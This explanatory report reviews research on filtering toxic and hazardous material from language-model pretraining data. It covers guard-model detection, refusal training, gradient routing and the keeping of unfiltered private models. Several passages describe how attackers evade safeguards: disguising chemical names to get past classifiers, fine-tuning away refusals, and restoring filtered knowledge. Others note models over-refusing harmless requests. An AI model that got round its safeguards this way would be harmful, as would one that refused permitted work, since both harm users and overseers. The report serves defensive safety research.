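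A developer can change how toxic text is presented to the model instead of deleting it or leaving it as it is. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining*, keeping much of the information in harmful web pages. They rated each page from 0 to 5 for harmfulness, taking the higher of the scores from a language model and their small classifier so that they would miss fewer harmful pages.

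They then used the harmful material in several ways:

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with added context, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. One original page offers a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with a form for comments underneath. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was. The rewritten texts come to about 100 billion tokens.
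- The pages with the worst scores, 4 and 5, became conversations in which someone asks for something harmful and the other speaker politely refuses and explains why.
- Those conversations in turn became articles about ethics, so that the model would also meet the lessons outside a dialogue.
- The team inserted a special tag to mark potentially unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure favours continuations after which the model is unlikely to produce the tag.

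Attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the whole package, compared with 38.8% without it. The model trained with the package did equally well on standard tests of ability but was somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. These figures measure what the model will write rather than how well it recognises harmful text written by others.

Rewriting and tagging may affect detection quite differently. The rewritten postcard page teaches a model that lynchings happened and why they were wrong, but it doesn't show how people who approve of lynching talk about it, which a moderator has to recognise. Rewriting could therefore preserve the history while removing much of the evidence a classifier relies on.

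Tagging leaves toxic passages in the training data and labels them. To predict where the label will appear, the model has to learn which text is unsafe, so the label's probability works as a built-in harm score. The search procedure already uses this score while the model generates text, and a developer could presumably use it to screen messages from users.

Prabhumoye and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023, with one method that added a toxicity score to each piece of training text and another that added a sentence stating whether the text was toxic. To get harmless text, the developer begins the prompt with the label for it. Li's team compared both methods with its own. On ToxiGen prompts, they gave toxicity scores of 22.0 and 19.0, far below the clean model's 41.4. But they barely helped on RealToxicityPrompts, where they scored 28.3 and 30.1 against 31.2. Apparently, a model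 that has learned what a label means can still continue a toxic prompt with toxic text.

Maini and colleagues also argue that it matters when the tags are introduced. Other researchers had added such tags during fine-tuning, and Maini's team reports that further fine-tuning on harmless data then broke the link between tag and harm. If the same is true of detection, a company that plans to adapt a model repeatedly would have a reason to teach it about toxicity early.

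### Can fine-tuning close the gap?

Guard models are also trained on labelled examples, which might make up for anything missing from pretraining. Longpre's detection scores come from models that had already had such training. Each model was trained on a toxicity dataset for 10,000 steps of 128 examples, compared with the 500 steps Meta used for Llama Guard. The heavily filtered model was still clearly behind on DynaHate, though it had almost caught up on ToxiGen.

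In the same paper, the team also tested how far fine-tuning can make up for pretraining data from the wrong years. They pretrained models on web pages collected up to different years, then fine-tuned and tested them on dated news articles, tweets and scientific papers. Each year of mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the test data lowered scores by about 2.8 points on average. For pretraining data, the loss was only about 0.4 points per year, but it remained even when models were fine-tuned on examples from the right period. Slang and coded insults also change from year to year, so a moderation model built on an old base model may lose accuracy in the same way.

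A developer could add examples of the missing abuse to the fine-tuning set. This should work for kinds of abuse the developer can name and collect. It is less promising for kinds nobody thought to include, which people trying to get past a moderator have a strong incentive to find.

Prompted classifiers aren't fine-tuned, so they can't learn from labeled examples what pretraining left out. Longpre's team tested only fine-tuned models but suspects its findings also apply to prompted ones. If so, removing toxic text could weaken detection more for a platform that prompts a model with a written policy than for one that trains its own classifier.

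### From small models to current ones

The models in these experiments have 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Some current guard models are no bigger, such as the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion, but their base models were usually trained on far more text. Longpre's models were each trained on about 185 billion tokens, while Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion, nearly 130 times as many. If only 0.1% of a corpus the size of Beam's were toxic, it would still contain about 24 billion toxic tokens, which is more than all the clean text in Li's experiment and about four times the largest amount of 4chan text.

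If a model needs a certain number of examples to learn what abuse looks like, the toxic text that a light filter leaves in a very large corpus should be enough. If the proportion of toxic text matters more, as in Li's toy experiment, where rare patterns had to compete with common ones for space, a small proportion could leave toxicity entangled with other concepts however large the corpus. This should be less of a problem in larger models, which have more dimensions and so less need to let concepts overlap.

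But a larger model can depend more on its pretraining data. In the experiment on the age of data, the mismatch in pretraining had almost no effect on models with 20 million parameters and a clear effect on those with 1.5 billion. Longpre's team suggests that the smaller models couldn't pick up such subtle differences. Similarly, a larger model might learn more from toxic text and so lose more when a developer removes it.

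AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a guard model on a busy service has to run at a very low false-positive rate. At that rate, two classifiers with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90 could catch the same amount of abuse, or one could catch far more than the other.

A direct test would compare two large base models that differ only in whether a filter removed toxic text from their pretraining data. A developer would fine-tune both on the same guard-model data, set their thresholds so that each flags the same small share of harmless messages, and compare how much abuse they catch. The test set should include coded language and reclaimed slurs that are missing from the fine-tuning data, since easy examples could hide a difference, as they nearly did on ToxiGen. Testing both models as prompted classifiers before fine-tuning would show how much of any gap the fine-tuning closed.

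On the present evidence, a light toxicity filter probably does little harm to a guard model with good training data. It may not do much good either, since removing the most toxic 2% of C4 didn't change how much toxic text the model generated in Longpre's tests. The filters heavy enough to halve toxic generation also did real damage to detection. Longpre and colleagues therefore advise developers to prioritize detection during pretraining and reduce toxic generation afterwards. That advice suits a company that releases only the finished assistant, but it is riskier for one that publishes its base model, because anyone can then download a model trained on abusive text but not yet trained to avoid producing it.

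## Can a model without hazardous technical knowledge still recognise dangerous requests?

If a developer removes weapons science from a model's training data, the model may not recognise when someone asks about it. Rathi and Radford trace this worry to a 2021 essay by J. Wu on training antiracist models. On this view, it is better to teach a model the bad material and then how to respond to it.

The usual reply is that recognising a subject takes much less knowledge than mastering it. A receptionist at a law firm that doesn't handle tax can recognise a tax question and turn the caller away without knowing any tax law. But if the firm helps people avoid tax legally and turns away those who want to evade it, the receptionist would need to know quite a lot of tax law to sort the calls.

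Some safety tasks only require a model to recognise a topic, such as refusing everything about nerve agents. Others require it to distinguish between requests on the same topic, such as allowing a toxicology student's questions while blocking a poisoner's. There is fairly good evidence that a filtered model can recognise a topic, at least when people state it openly. There is much less evidence on whether it can distinguish between requests within a topic, and the evidence that exists suggests that it can't.

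### Models that never studied medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to stop them from learning medicine. Models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so medicine served as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. The researchers counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or non-medical genetics. The filter therefore had to separate closely related subjects, as a filter for weapons science would have to.

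The comparison covered three methods. Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the original.

Medical text is spread across many documents, so filtering whole documents is imprecise. The document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so many of the documents left in the corpus still had a few. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could suppress medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to knowledge of biology.

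To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing power the filter had in effect wasted:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold and document filtering about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size, which suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger.

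A 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine corresponds to a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If each doubling of compute cut the loss by 3.4%, for example, 7,000 times as much compute (nearly 13 doublings) would cut it by about 36%. The 7,000 figure also seems to involve some extrapolation. Training compute in this setup grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would be smaller than any in the main series.

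Other tests confirm that the filtered models knew very little medicine. They scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the largest models answered health questions in their own words, those trained with token filtering were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no effect on subjects further from medicine.

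Some answers suggest that the models misidentified what the questions were about. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. When asked how adults get botulism, the loss-masking model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, so it seems unlikely to recognise a medical question.

### Training them to refuse

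Rathi and Radford tested this by training the 1.8-billion-parameter models, which had already learned to hold a conversation, to refuse medical questions. They fine-tuned each model to give a one-sentence refusal to common health questions from the HealthSearchQA dataset and to respond normally to general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with the medical ones removed.

The researchers then gave the models new questions from both datasets and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals. A model that had learned correctly would refuse the health questions and answer the others. The researchers repeated the refusal training three times with different random seeds.

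| Pretraining data | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Token removal | About twice the baseline rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the baseline rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly above its rate for general questions | Nearly as high as for health questions |

The model trained without medical tokens was the best at refusing medical questions. This is strong evidence that a model does not need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. But only token removal gave this benefit. Loss masking made little difference, and the model trained on filtered documents had trouble telling medical questions from non-medical ones.

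Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models learned to distinguish material they had trained on from material they had not. The word "botulism" hardly ever appeared in the token-removal model's training data, and refusal training can teach the model to refuse requests containing such unfamiliar words. The unfiltered model was trained on text about botulism, gardening and French history, so it has to learn which of these familiar subjects to refuse.

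The result for loss masking fits this explanation. Medical words appeared in that model's input throughout pretraining, so they would have been less unfamiliar, although the model never learned to predict them. The document-filtered model's training data also contained medical words, scattered through the remaining documents. Medicine may therefore have been neither familiar enough nor strange enough to stand out, though the researchers don't explain this model's failure. When they instead trained the models to refuse with a single special token rather than a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few general questions, so its failure may have come partly from difficulty learning to write refusals.

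The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise medical text without refusal training, by fitting linear probes to tell medical tokens from others. The probes did only marginally worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

### When strangeness is a poor guide

These results seem to conflict with findings by Longpre's and Li's teams that models trained on less toxic text were worse at detecting toxicity. Rathi and Radford argue that the two tasks are different. Toxic statements mostly consist of ordinary words, which a filtered model has seen many times in harmless contexts. For example, the claim that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools contains no unusual words, so a model can't detect it by its unfamiliarity and has to understand what it means.

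By the same reasoning, recognising a dangerous request in ordinary words may be closer to recognising toxicity than to recognising medical text. People searching for health advice name the illness that worries them, but people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers replaced chemical names with innocent words. That would remove the cue that seems to have helped the token-removal model. Rathi and Radford's experiment therefore covers the easy case, in which nobody is hiding the subject.

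A model that refuses requests because they are unfamiliar might also refuse harmless ones, such as a request to explain the rules of a board game published after its pretraining data was collected. The experiment didn't test this, because its general questions were all about subjects the models had trained on.

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models could make distinctions within medicine by training probes to separate neurology research papers from infectious disease papers. All the models were about equally good at separating either subject from non-medical text. But models trained with token filtering were substantially worse than the unfiltered model at separating the two subjects from each other, and also worse than the document-filtered model, apparently because a model that has read about neither subject has difficulty telling them apart.

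The researchers conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects. If a developer removes virology from the training data, the model might recognise questions about making a vaccine and making a virus more contagious as the same kind of request. It could refuse both but would struggle to answer the first and refuse the second.

This test used the smallest models, with 61 million parameters. The gap in recognising medicine as a whole closed as models grew, and the gap within medicine might close too. But a larger model would still need a source for the extra information, and the filter also becomes more effective as models grow.

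### Giving the classifier a textbook

A developer could also supply the missing knowledge when the model needs it. O'Brien's team showed that their filtered models could use biological information given in a prompt, but how far that result applies to classifiers depends on how the test was designed.

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers related to biological threats. They wanted questions that an expert could answer without help and that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. The models saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version, where the filtered models did well.

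A user with a search tool could give a filtered model the information its developer removed, which is a weakness of filtering for people worried about misuse. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a user could also read the search results without the model, so the model may add little. They also describe a possible advantage for companies that keep their models' weights private, which could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when serving trusted users.

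The same arrangement might work for classifiers. The chatbot and the classifier could start from the same filtered base model, but only the classifier's prompt would include reference text about the hazard. Users would never see that text, and the classifier would return only a score. None of the studies discussed here tested a filtered classifier with reference text.

The open-book test is encouraging but much easier than classification. Its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the right abstract, so a model could succeed by finding the relevant sentence. A classifier would first have to find the right page of the reference text. The user's message may also describe a variation that the text doesn't mention, or use none of its terms.

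How well the method works probably depends on what the filter leaves behind. For example, a list of banned chemicals helps a classifier only if the classifier knows enough general chemistry to work out which substance a user is describing, and it may not if the filter also removed much of organic chemistry.

A classifier supplied with a large amount of text would also need more computation, because it would have to process the text along with each exchange. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of only a few hundred words. A small first classifier could reduce the computation by passing on only the exchanges that touch on the subject.

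Circuit breaking, another safeguard, could interfere with this plan. It is a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal activations when the model processes harmful text. When O'Brien's team combined it with filtering, the models did badly on the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. That is useful in a chatbot, but circuit breaking is designed to erase the information that a linear probe could read, and a classifier may need that information. A developer who wants both circuit breaking and a classifier would probably have to build the classifier from a copy of the model without circuit breaking.

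Circuit breaking did not protect the models completely either. All of the defences failed when attackers could both fine-tune a model on biology and put the relevant passage in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford point out that a classifier's job could be easier when the user has to supply knowledge the model lacks. A capable model would have to reason at length about the supplied material before it could answer, and a classifier could read that reasoning as well as the question. A user who disguised the request might find it harder to disguise the whole chain of reasoning.

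### A filtered model that became a classifier

OpenAI has already built a classifier from a filtered model, though not as an experiment. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the models' pretraining data, reusing the CBRN filters it had made for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which describes OpenAI's tests of how attackers might misuse gpt-oss, adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

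OpenAI then trained gpt-oss-safeguard from these models, adding no biological or cybersecurity data. As described earlier, it applied several policies at once slightly more accurately than gpt-5-thinking. A developer can therefore filter one hazardous subject from a model's pretraining data and still turn the model into a good general-purpose moderator.

This is much weaker evidence about classifying requests in biology. OpenAI reports no separate score for biology, and its two public test sets cover moderation in general, so a model could misclassify every hard question about pathogens and still score almost as well on both.

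There is also no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to compare with. OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, did better than the larger safeguard model on the multi-policy test, but this doesn't show that the filter caused the difference. The two may differ in size, starting model and training, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it filtered the data of the model behind Safety Reasoner.

It is unclear whether the filter kept hazardous knowledge out of gpt-oss. To find out what an attacker could do with the larger model, OpenAI trained it to comply with unsafe requests and browse the web, and trained it further on biology data from experts. The resulting model showed "notable strength" on written questions about biology and harm. Every model tested beat the average human score of 40% on 350 questions about solving problems in virology experiments, but all scored below the typical expert's 42% on 108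 questions about faulty laboratory procedures.

Most of the open models in OpenAI's comparison came close to these results on at least some tests, and none was consistently best. So the filter doesn't seem to have put gpt-oss far behind other open models in biology. However, the gpt-oss models could search the web and the other open models could not, and the attack version had extra biology training, so some of its strength may not have come from pretraining. If gpt-oss kept most of its knowledge of biology, then gpt-oss-safeguard is not an example of a classifier without such knowledge.

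Other developers' models provide no better evidence. O'Brien and colleagues list several companies that mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data, including Google in its Gemma 3 report. None gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. Google's ShieldGemma classifiers come from the same Gemma family, but without those details or a comparable model trained on unfiltered data, we can't tell from their scores how filtering affects a classifier.

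In OpenAI's two-step moderation for biology, small classifiers flag content and Safety Reasoner reviews what they flag. A developer might use a similar split to limit the problems caused by a filtered model's missing knowledge. If Rathi and Radford's results carry over, the filtered model could do the flagging when users name the subject openly. A more knowledgeable model could do the review, which requires making distinctions within the subject.

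To screen requests, a model trained without hazardous technical knowledge should decline to judge those it doesn't understand instead of guessing, and current models often guess. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b answered 14.2% correctly and 82.2% incorrectly without web access, so it declined to answer fewer than 4% of the questions. A classifier with the same habit might confidently label a compound harmless because it had never heard of it. However, OpenAI tested the model as a chatbot, and it may behave differently when it classifies content against a policy.

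Training a model to admit ignorance can interfere with its safety training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes an experiment that taught models to refuse both when they didn't know the answer and when the request was unsafe. Models that learned to refuse unsafe requests first became substantially worse at general tasks and factual questions. Models trained in the opposite order learned both kinds of refusal and kept their abilities. The experiment used chat models, but a developer who wants a classifier to report both "harmful" and "unsure" might run into a similar problem.

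### Comparing twins

Researchers could answer this question with the same kind of experiment as for toxicity filters, by comparing two base models that differ only in whether the hazardous subject was filtered out of their training data. They would train both models as classifiers on the same examples. These examples should contain little technical detail about the subject, or the filtered model could learn from them what the filter removed.

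The choice of test questions is the most important part of this design. If Rathi and Radford are right, the twins will probably perform equally well on requests that name the subject openly, so the test should also include disguised requests, harmless questions on unfamiliar subjects, and pairs of permitted and prohibited questions about the same substance or organism. Running each test with and without reference text in the prompt would show whether a developer can supply the missing knowledge afterwards.

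Amazon has used questions of the last kind to test its own chatbots. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a test in which experts wrote safe and dangerous questions about individual chemicals, which the model saw as drawings of their molecular structure. The experts also wrote accurate answers to the safe questions and criteria for a proper refusal of the dangerous ones. To do well, a model has to identify the chemical from the drawing, assess its hazards, decide whether to answer and then get the chemistry right. The drawing doesn't include a name that the model could match against a list. For a classifier, researchers could drop the final step and score only the decision whether to answer.

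Such questions are expensive to write. WMDP, the weapons-knowledge test that O'Brien's team used, cost more than $200,000 for its questions and documents, according to its developers. A useful comparison might need a similar number of questions. If one twin judged 80% of them correctly and the other 75%, researchers would need roughly 1,100 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer by giving both twins the same questions and comparing the answers one by one.

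The experiment could use the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues have released, along with their unfiltered model, which has the same architecture and amount of training. These models have 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of the model that Meta turned into Llama Guard, so anyone with modest computing resources could run a first version.

A null result from these models would be hard to interpret, though. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and on the harder subset it scored only about 43%, where guessing gives 25%. If neither model has much virology knowledge, both may fail on the borderline questions, and filtering will appear not to harm classification. A convincing test needs an unfiltered model that can answer those questions well, which would require pretraining two much larger models.

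## Can developers filter the released model and keep another for safety work?

A developer could release a model trained on filtered data and keep an unfiltered one in-house to write training data for classifiers, supply reference answers and serve as a baseline in tests. The developer would have to pay for the second model and guard it against theft and misuse. Some safety tools also depend on the released model itself, so a second model can't replace them.

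### Six ways to get a second model

The simplest way is to pretrain two models, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus. A training run takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens floating-point operations, so two full runs of the same size take twice the compute of one.

A fork is cheaper. The developer trains one model on filtered data for 90% of the run, copies it and finishes the copies separately, adding the hazardous documents to only one of them:

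0.9C + 0.1C + 0.1C = 1.1C

Developers can train a single model for a fraction f of the run, then split it into one model for release and another for safety work. Training both this way takes (2 − f) times the compute of one full run. The shared part has to use filtered data, because developers can't reliably remove harmful knowledge from the released model afterwards.

The developer could train a smaller unfiltered model alongside the released one. With a tenth of the parameters and the same number of tokens, it would add 0.1C of compute, for a total of 1.1C. The developer could also avoid new pretraining by using an unfiltered model from a few years ago or a guard model from another organisation. Finally, the developer could train a single model in a way that confines hazardous knowledge to removable parts of it.

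| Source of the second model | Extra pretraining cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate full run | 1C | Price |
| Fork after 90% | 0.1C | It learns the hazardous material late |
| A tenth of the parameters | 0.1C | It knows less than a full-sized model |
| Older unfiltered model | None | It falls behind new language and science |
| Another organisation's guard model | None | The developer doesn't control its training |
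| Same run, with removable parts | About 0.05C in one small test | Researchers have tried it only on fairly small models |

These figures assume that both versions use the hardware equally well and, except in the last row, train on the same number of tokens. They leave out filtering, failed runs, assistant training, testing and running the models. The multiplier of 6 is approximate. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 in their own runs, mainly because they saved memory by repeating some calculations. But the ratios don't change as long as both models have the same multiplier.

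The best option depends on the job. A small unfiltered model might work well as a classifier but would be a poor source of reference answers for testing a larger model.

### Adding the hazardous text late

A fork works only if the private copy can learn at the end of training what it missed earlier. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 800-million-parameter models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained a shared model on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, then fine-tuned copies of it, each on one more subject mixed with ordinary text to limit forgetting. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

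Although each subject had only about 40 million tokens, the copies predicted text on their subjects about as well as models trained on those subjects throughout pretraining. Freezing the shared model and training a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each subject worked about as well. A developer could then keep the sensitive subject in a separate file instead of storing a second full model.

However, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that a model may learn a subject less effectively from later fine-tuning than from pretraining. O'Brien's filtered models also resisted 300 million tokens of retraining on threat-related papers, and that resistance could hinder developers as well as attackers.

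The developer has much more material, though. O'Brien's team used the stronger of its filters to remove 8.42% of the documents from a 500-billion-token corpus. If those documents were of average length, they held about 42 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the attack used. Rathi and Radford found that filtering brings most of its benefit early in training. They conclude that a developer could restore dual-use material (useful for both good and harm) fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still find this expensive.

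Evo 2, a model of DNA, shows why an unfiltered version of a model is useful for measuring how well filtering worked. Its developers excluded viral genomes from its training data, and other researchers later fine-tuned it on such genomes. This improved some of its dual-use abilities, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, we can't tell how much of the ability lost to filtering returned.

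To test a fork with language models, researchers could start from the filtered model that O'Brien's team released from the end of its main training stage of 500 billion tokens, then add the removed subject in the final 50 billion. A developer doing this from the beginning would need about 1.09 times the compute of training one model to produce both versions.

### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, any document can change any parameter. After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error. Knowledge of virology therefore spreads across the network, which makes it hard to find and delete.

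Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed using labels on the text to control where the model learns from it. In its simplest form, the method adds a mask to the usual update:

new value = old value − learning rate × mask × gradient

For hazardous text, the mask is 1 for a small set of dedicated parameters and 0 for the rest, so only the dedicated parameters learn from that text. The developer can delete them after training.

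Cloud's team first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, treating stories about forests and trees as the material to remove. They added spare neurons to some layers, steered what the model learned from the forest stories towards those neurons, and deleted them at the end. A little more training on the other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

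When all the forest stories were labelled, ordinary filtering removed the subject more robustly than routing. When the researchers left some of them unlabelled, routing removed more than filtering did. Filtering leaves every unlabelled story in the training data. With routing, the dedicated neurons learn about forests from the labelled stories and then help to predict the unlabelled ones, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and did so more as the researchers routed more text.

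They then tried a 0.7-billion-parameter model, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the dedicated neurons damaged the model badly at first, raising its loss by 1.69 on papers related to biological threats and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief training on ordinary text and an attempt to reteach virology from two papers, its loss was 0.18 above the original on the threat-related papers but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The gap on the papers was nearly as large when the researchers ignored the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than its knowledge of those words.

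### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Cloud's method interrupts the gradient during the backward pass, which also alters the updates to other parameters. Shilov and colleagues instead compute all the gradients normally and then set the unwanted ones to zero. Their method disrupts training less and lets less of the target subject reach the shared parameters.

They trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as a harmless stand-in for weapons science. In each layer, they dedicated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons to biology. The training program then treated three groups of articles differently:

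| Articles | While the model predicts the text | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network is active | Only the dedicated ones |
| A random 10% of the others | The dedicated parameters are switched off | Only the shared ones |
| The remaining 90% of the others | The whole network is active | All of them |

Training on the second group teaches the model to work without its biology parameters. Training on the third group lets those parameters absorb any biology it contains, since an article about a chemist or a hospital may include some.

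After training, the researchers set the dedicated parameters to zero. They compared the resulting model with models trained on filtered data, using a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows the share of its full training compute that an ordinary model would need to match each version. A low figure for biology means successful removal.

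| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Routing, after removal | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Routing removed the most biology while keeping more of the related sciences than the strict filter. It did slightly worse on general knowledge than ordinary training. The filtered models did better there because they were trained on other articles in place of the biology ones.

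The removal was also hard for an attacker to reverse. Fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the model's original performance on biology, the same as for the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million for the weak one. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone unlearning, a treatment meant to suppress that knowledge, needed only 13 million.

To measure absorption, Shilov's team trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for removal. In one run they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After removal, the model's Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage was lower for larger models, though the largest model in the comparison was tiny by current standards.

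### Does one run produce two good models?

For safety work, the version that keeps the dedicated parameters matters as much as the one without them. In Shilov's main experiment, the version that kept them was poor at biology, and an ordinary model could match it with 15% of the compute. The dedicated parameters were few, and the shared ones had learned nothing from the labelled biology articles. A company that kept this version to write reference answers about biology would be relying on a model with weak knowledge of the subject.

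The researchers then relaxed the separation by dedicating four times as many neurons to biology and letting biology articles also update some shared parameters. The full version matched an ordinary model trained with 70% of the computing. But the version after removal rose from 1% to 12% on the same measure, so it kept more biology than either filtered model. The developer has to decide how much expertise to give up in the private model in order to remove more from the public one.

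Roland's team got a better result from a different design. They kept a large shared core in each layer and added a small module for each sensitive subject. Text on virology, for example, always trained the virology module and sometimes the core. One training run could then produce several versions of the model, such as one with virology but no cybersecurity. With four subjects, one run was equivalent to training five filtered models, but used only the compute of one. At 800 million parameters, these versions did about as well as separately filtered models, both on the subjects they kept and on those they lost. Switching on all the modules did not reduce performance, whereas combining LoRA adapters usually did.

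Labels again made a large difference. When the team labelled only half of the training data, an ordinary model needed 85% of its full training to match the filtered models on the subjects that filtering was meant to remove, while the modular model needed 60%.

Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal improved as models grew. But they ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and their standard attack used just about 0.5 million tokens per subject. Their models also had no assistant training, and such training might strengthen the separation or undo it. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because a released chatbot and a helpful-only model both need assistant training.

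*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. But it trains add-ons to a frozen pretrained model, so its results apply to behaviour learned after pretraining. They can't show whether routing would confine knowledge of a science that a model learns throughout pretraining.

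### Where a second model can't help

A linear probe reads the activations of the model serving the user, so a developer can't simply move it to an unfiltered version. If filtering leaves the released model knowing less about weapons, the probe may have a weaker signal. This is partly an inference, but Rathi and Radford's filtered models did yield weaker probes for telling medical subjects apart.

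The developer could instead run a separate unfiltered classifier on every exchange. A classifier with a tenth of the chatbot's parameters would add roughly a tenth to the computation needed for each token, while a probe adds almost nothing. Cloud and colleagues propose monitoring a removable module dedicated to a particular ability, and treating strong activity there as a sign that the model is using that ability. The module has to be present for this to work, so the developer would have to process the exchange a second time with it switched on, and show the user only what the model wrote with it off. That would take far more computation than a probe, and it is only a proposal so far.

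Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar limit. An unfiltered twin's score shows what a thief or a trusted user could do with the twin, not what the public could do with the filtered model. To measure that, the developer has to test a helpful-only version of the filtered model, both alone and with search tools and documents.

A safety model that isn't updated becomes less effective over time, because its training data lacks the latest slang and laboratory techniques and the released model may eventually have more knowledge than it does. The company can keep training it on recent text, but then it has to pay for the updates and collect the hazardous part of the new material.

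Knowledge can also pass from the private model to the public one. Reflection AI used its separate safety model as one of two teachers for Beam. Both teachers came from the same pretrained checkpoint, so neither had pretraining knowledge that the other lacked. If a developer used an unfiltered model as a teacher, the released model might learn some of what had been filtered out of its own training data. The risk probably depends on the teaching material. O'Brien and colleagues describe work by Lee and colleagues (2025), who suppressed abilities through distillation, training a student model to imitate another model on filtered data. Their students had at most 500 million parameters. A developer could therefore teach from an unfiltered model while leaving out hazardous subjects, but would have to check the teaching text.

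### Guarding the unrestricted model

A private safety model can be dangerous because it contains hazardous scientific knowledge, because it doesn't refuse harmful requests, or both. Refusals are a minor obstacle to someone who has stolen the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can undo existing safety training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. If stolen, an unfiltered chatbot is therefore nearly as dangerous as its helpful-only version.

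A private unfiltered model adds less risk if the company's chatbot is also unfiltered, because the same knowledge is already on every machine that answers customers. If the company filters its chatbot, it can keep the unfiltered model on a few isolated machines, which should be easier to defend. But that model then becomes the obvious target for theft, and filtering the chatbot gives no protection if someone steals the unfiltered model.

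A developer could store a removable module apart from the core model and load it only when needed, so someone who stole only the core would not get the module. But each module in Roland's 800-million-parameter model had only about 49 million parameters, and a file that small would be easier to steal than the whole model.

Refusals matter more for insiders who can only type questions into a model, because they can't fine-tune it to stop refusing. Giving them a helpful-only version removes that barrier. To limit misuse, the company could log every prompt, require a second person's approval for sensitive subjects, or let most staff submit jobs that return a trained classifier without showing the harmful text.

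That text needs its own protection, because anyone who obtains a reference answer about a weapon can read it, and copying a document is much easier than stealing a large model. O'Brien's team released its models but withheld the documents its filter had removed. Researchers have to apply for access to the threat-related papers that came with WMDP. A developer must also keep generated harmful text out of its next pretraining corpus, or the next filtered model could learn from it.

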